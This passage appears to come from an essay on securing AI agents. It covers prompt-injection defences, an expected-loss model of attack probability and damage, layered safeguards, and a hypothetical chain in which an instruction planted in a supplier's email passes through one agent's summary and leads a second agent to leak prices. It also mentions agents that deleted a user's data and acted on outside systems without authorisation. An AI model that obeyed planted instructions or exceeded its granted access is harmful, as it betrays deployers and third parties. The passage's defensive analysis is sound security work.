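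Xiang and colleagues respond by letting plans and policies change while limiting what the model approving those changes can see. That model would receive a structured record of the task and the proposed change, but never the web page or email that prompted the change. They also suggest having the agent state every instruction it intends to follow. Ordinary software would then trace the words to their source and block any instruction that came from untrusted text, or ask the user about it.

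A third proposal has a model write a small checking program for each step. If the user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program might accept a number only from the correct table cell and ignore the surrounding text.

These are research proposals, and they give up part of the appeal of security by design. Xiang and colleagues accept that a complete formal guarantee is impossible once a model takes part in security decisions. They aim to stop easy attacks and make the rest harder. An attacker could also still influence the system through a structured record. If a web page recommends a malicious software package, the record may contain only the package's name, which looks harmless.

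They reply that human assistants also fall for phishing emails, and that employers don't demand perfection from them. I-beams and interlocks are a poor comparison for an assistant that has to handle unexpected situations. A narrow agent, such as the chatbot that only sends customers links, can still have a firm security guarantee, and its deployer has little reason to accept less.

### Putting deployment first

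Leveson uses a valve to explain why safety depends on context. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability, the probability that it will do what its specification requires, in isolation. But a statement about the valve's safety is meaningless without information about the plant around it. Leveson therefore calls safety "a system property, not a component property". She counts people, managers and surroundings as parts of the system, along with machines, so her argument covers both how a developer designs an agent and how a company uses it.

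By this reasoning, an attack success rate is closer to a measure of reliability than of safety. The same 2% rate meant a few bad summaries for the news service but a possible disaster for the company that connected its mailboxes.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by considering misuse. They want most defences against it to be outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For example, email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They also expect identifying a malicious account afterwards to be much easier than building good judgement into the model, because an account may have made hundreds of requests. Anthropic did find the spying campaign from a pattern of activity, but too late for some victims.

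The two authors' essay is mainly about misuse, and they think its argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. They also accept that models should refuse to produce a few kinds of content that are harmful however they are used, such as child sexual abuse material. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or the deployment, and that blanket statements either way do not help. This is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how to choose where to intervene.

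Agents have also weakened the essay's premise that a model sees only an isolated request, such as one email or one question about biology. That was a reasonable picture in 2024, but an agent that carries out most of an attack sees much more, as Claude did when it sorted the stolen data. Attackers can still hide the context by splitting up the work, but that takes effort and makes the agent less convenient to use.

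A more practical objection is that deployers may be unable to secure their agents. The Singapore AI Safety Institute points out that developers alone cannot enforce least privilege, because deployers control what an agent can do in practice. It cites advice from Huawei Cloud that people deploying OpenClaw should not grant permissions "with a single click to save time". The advice is good, but many of those people are home users with no security training. Even a deployer who knows what to protect may lack the controls to do it, as Lemkin did on Replit.

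The institute proposes that whoever controls the product should isolate the agent. That is the developer if it sells the finished product, and otherwise the deployer and the cloud platform. This seems the best defence of putting deployment first, because harm can depend on context without the customer having to manage all of it.

### Expected loss

A simple formula helps to compare these approaches:

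expected loss = p × D

Training mostly lowers the chance that an agent takes a harmful action, while restricting its access mostly lowers the loss such an action can cause. System design can lower either. CaMeL's fixed plan makes some harmful actions impossible, while a cap on transfers limits how much one bad payment can cost.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the purchasing agent can reach contracts whose theft would cost the company €1 million, and that an instruction planted in an email has a 2% chance of working. Each malicious email then has an expected cost of €20,000. Better training that cuts the chance to 0.2% would reduce this to €2,000, as would restricting the agent to contracts worth €100,000. Doing both would reduce it to €200.

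The two improvements stop being equal when the attacker keeps trying. The next table uses the earlier formula for repeated independent attempts and assumes that the first success causes the whole loss:

| Malicious emails | No change | Chance cut tenfold | Access cut tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €20,000 | €2,000 | €2,000 |
| 100 | €867,000 | €181,000 | €87,000 |
| 1,000 | €1,000,000 | €865,000 | €100,000 |

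After 1,000 emails, at least one attack will probably have worked even on the better-trained model, so most of the benefit of training is gone. The limit on access still reduces the loss by 90%. It also makes the worst outcome less severe, so a company that could survive losing €100,000 but not €1 million should prefer the limit even when the expected losses are equal.

Access is also easier to verify than p. The company can list the agent's permissions, but it can estimate p only from tests, and a new attack may succeed more often than any it tested.

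A developer that trains a model to be harder to fool protects thousands of customers at once, including those who never adjust a setting, while each deployer has to restrict its own agent. Restrictions can also defeat the purpose of having the agent. If it can see only one supplier's contracts, it can't compare prices between suppliers. Restricting access doesn't always reduce the potential loss, either. If only one of ten contracts contains the secret that matters, hiding the other nine doesn't protect it.

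### How context changes both factors

The formula treats p and D as separate, but connecting an agent to something new usually changes both. If the company adds web search to the purchasing agent, strangers can reach the agent through web pages as well as email, and it has another way to send data out. If p doubles and D triples, the expected loss is six times as high, even though the model is the same.

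Ghosh and colleagues want testers to examine a model again inside the workflow where it will run, even if it has passed tests on its own, because some of its risks remain and new ones appear when it can chain tools together.

Lowering one factor can also raise the other. ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines*, a vendor's summary of an account by Anthropic, reports that by 2026 Claude routinely had access that could take down an internal service. Anthropic would have refused to grant such access a year earlier, but it was now making developers more productive. If p falls tenfold and a company responds by allowing ten times the possible loss, the expected loss stays the same and the worst case becomes ten times worse. The agent is then no safer, though the trade may still be a good one because the company gets more work done.

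Restrictions can also backfire if they constantly interrupt people. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. According to Leveson, the siren at Bhopal sounded 20 to 30 times a week for various purposes, so people could not tell a real emergency from a routine event.

D also does not always depend on the agent's access. If the agent reports a false bank account number and the manager makes the payment herself, the loss comes through her access. In the spying campaign, the losses fell on organisations that had never deployed the agent.

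Finally, D is only as small as the company thinks if the limits on access hold. In 2026, agents being tested acted on real outside systems without authorisation, as OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed.

### How protections work together

One protection can sometimes compensate when another fails or is removed. Replit's separate databases protect live data when the model doesn't follow instructions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's trained refusals kept working when OpenAI removed the outside checks. But the substitute may cover only part of what the original covered. Separate databases prevent the deletion of live data, while a model that followed instructions would also have left Lemkin's code alone.

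In other cases, protections inside and outside the model cover each other's gaps. A model can refuse a request that states a harmful purpose, while a provider can notice when many innocent-looking requests together form an attack. Xiang and colleagues hope to design both kinds of protection together. If the system passes a model only short, structured records, developers can train the model to judge those well, which should be easier than making it resist any text an attacker might write.

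A second layer of security adds little if it fails on the same things as the first. In Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, the testers caught 14.6% of those that the automatic screening blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed. Six catches are too few for a precise estimate, but the testers seem to have been less likely to catch the commands that got past the screening, where a second check was most useful. Multiplying the two failure rates would therefore have overstated how well the two layers worked together.

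Vendors can also add a default safeguard after an incident in one deployment. Replit separated its databases for everyone after Lemkin lost data, and Railway added a delay to deletions after PocketOS lost its data. Later customers get these protections even if they don't know about either incident.

Aviation shows what can happen when a manufacturer doesn't do this. Leveson describes how a cargo door opened on a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, in 1972. The pilot landed safely, and several groups of investigators and engineers recommended changes to the aircraft's design. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed a baggage handler and decided only to stop people from forcing the door. In 1974, the same kind of failure near Paris killed 346 people. The US aviation regulator then ordered changes to every DC-10 and a year later required all wide-bodied jets to be able to survive a large hole in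 the fuselage.

Optional fixes may go uninstalled. Before a 1994 crash that killed 264 people, China Airlines had received notice of a change to the aircraft's flight control computers. The notice was labelled "recommended" rather than "mandatory", so the airline postponed the work until the computers next needed repair. OpenClaw's sandbox is also optional, so each owner decides whether to use it. However, a fix is harder to make mandatory in open-source software, because nobody can order thousands of users to install it.

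### How secure parts can make an insecure whole

The Mars Polar Lander was lost during its descent in 1999. Leveson explains that the software treated noise from a sensor as a sign that the spacecraft had landed, and shut down the engines. Every part met its specification, because the software was supposed to shut down the engines when it received a signal from the landing legs. She calls this a component interaction accident, which more reliable parts would not have prevented.

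One step in EchoLeak was similar. The browser's list of approved sites and the service in Teams each worked as intended, but together they let data reach an attacker. Testers who checked either one alone might have found nothing wrong.

The same thing can happen with two agents. Suppose a company's first agent reads suppliers' emails and internal contracts, then saves summaries in a shared folder. It cannot send messages or change anything outside that folder. A second agent reads the folder and sends suppliers a weekly update, but never opens outside mail. Someone who checked each agent separately might decide that both satisfy Meta's Agents Rule of Two. But an instruction that a supplier plants in an email can pass into the first agent's summary and make the second agent send out another supplier's prices.

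The company could prevent this by labelling the summaries as untrusted and keeping the label when the summaries move between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues needed a similar fix for their connected CaMeL agents.

Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* that a group of agents can fail through misplaced trust even if each one is well protected. They imagine a team of agents that responds to computer break-ins. One agent misreads a log, others repeat its summary, and the mistake starts to look like a consensus. An attacker could do even more damage by impersonating the agent that approves actions, because its approval is the last check before a major step.

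These examples are hypothetical, and the comparison with human society does not show how often such failures will happen. But the basic problem is real, since Doug and Mira confirmed each other's mistake when both trusted the same Discord account.

Testing the whole arrangement would find some of these faults, but someone has to be responsible for it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute makes whoever operates the coordinating software responsible for records that span several agents. That works inside one company, but if the purchasing agent starts negotiating directly with a supplier's agent, there may be no such operator. Each company could then test its own agent thoroughly without anyone testing the two together.
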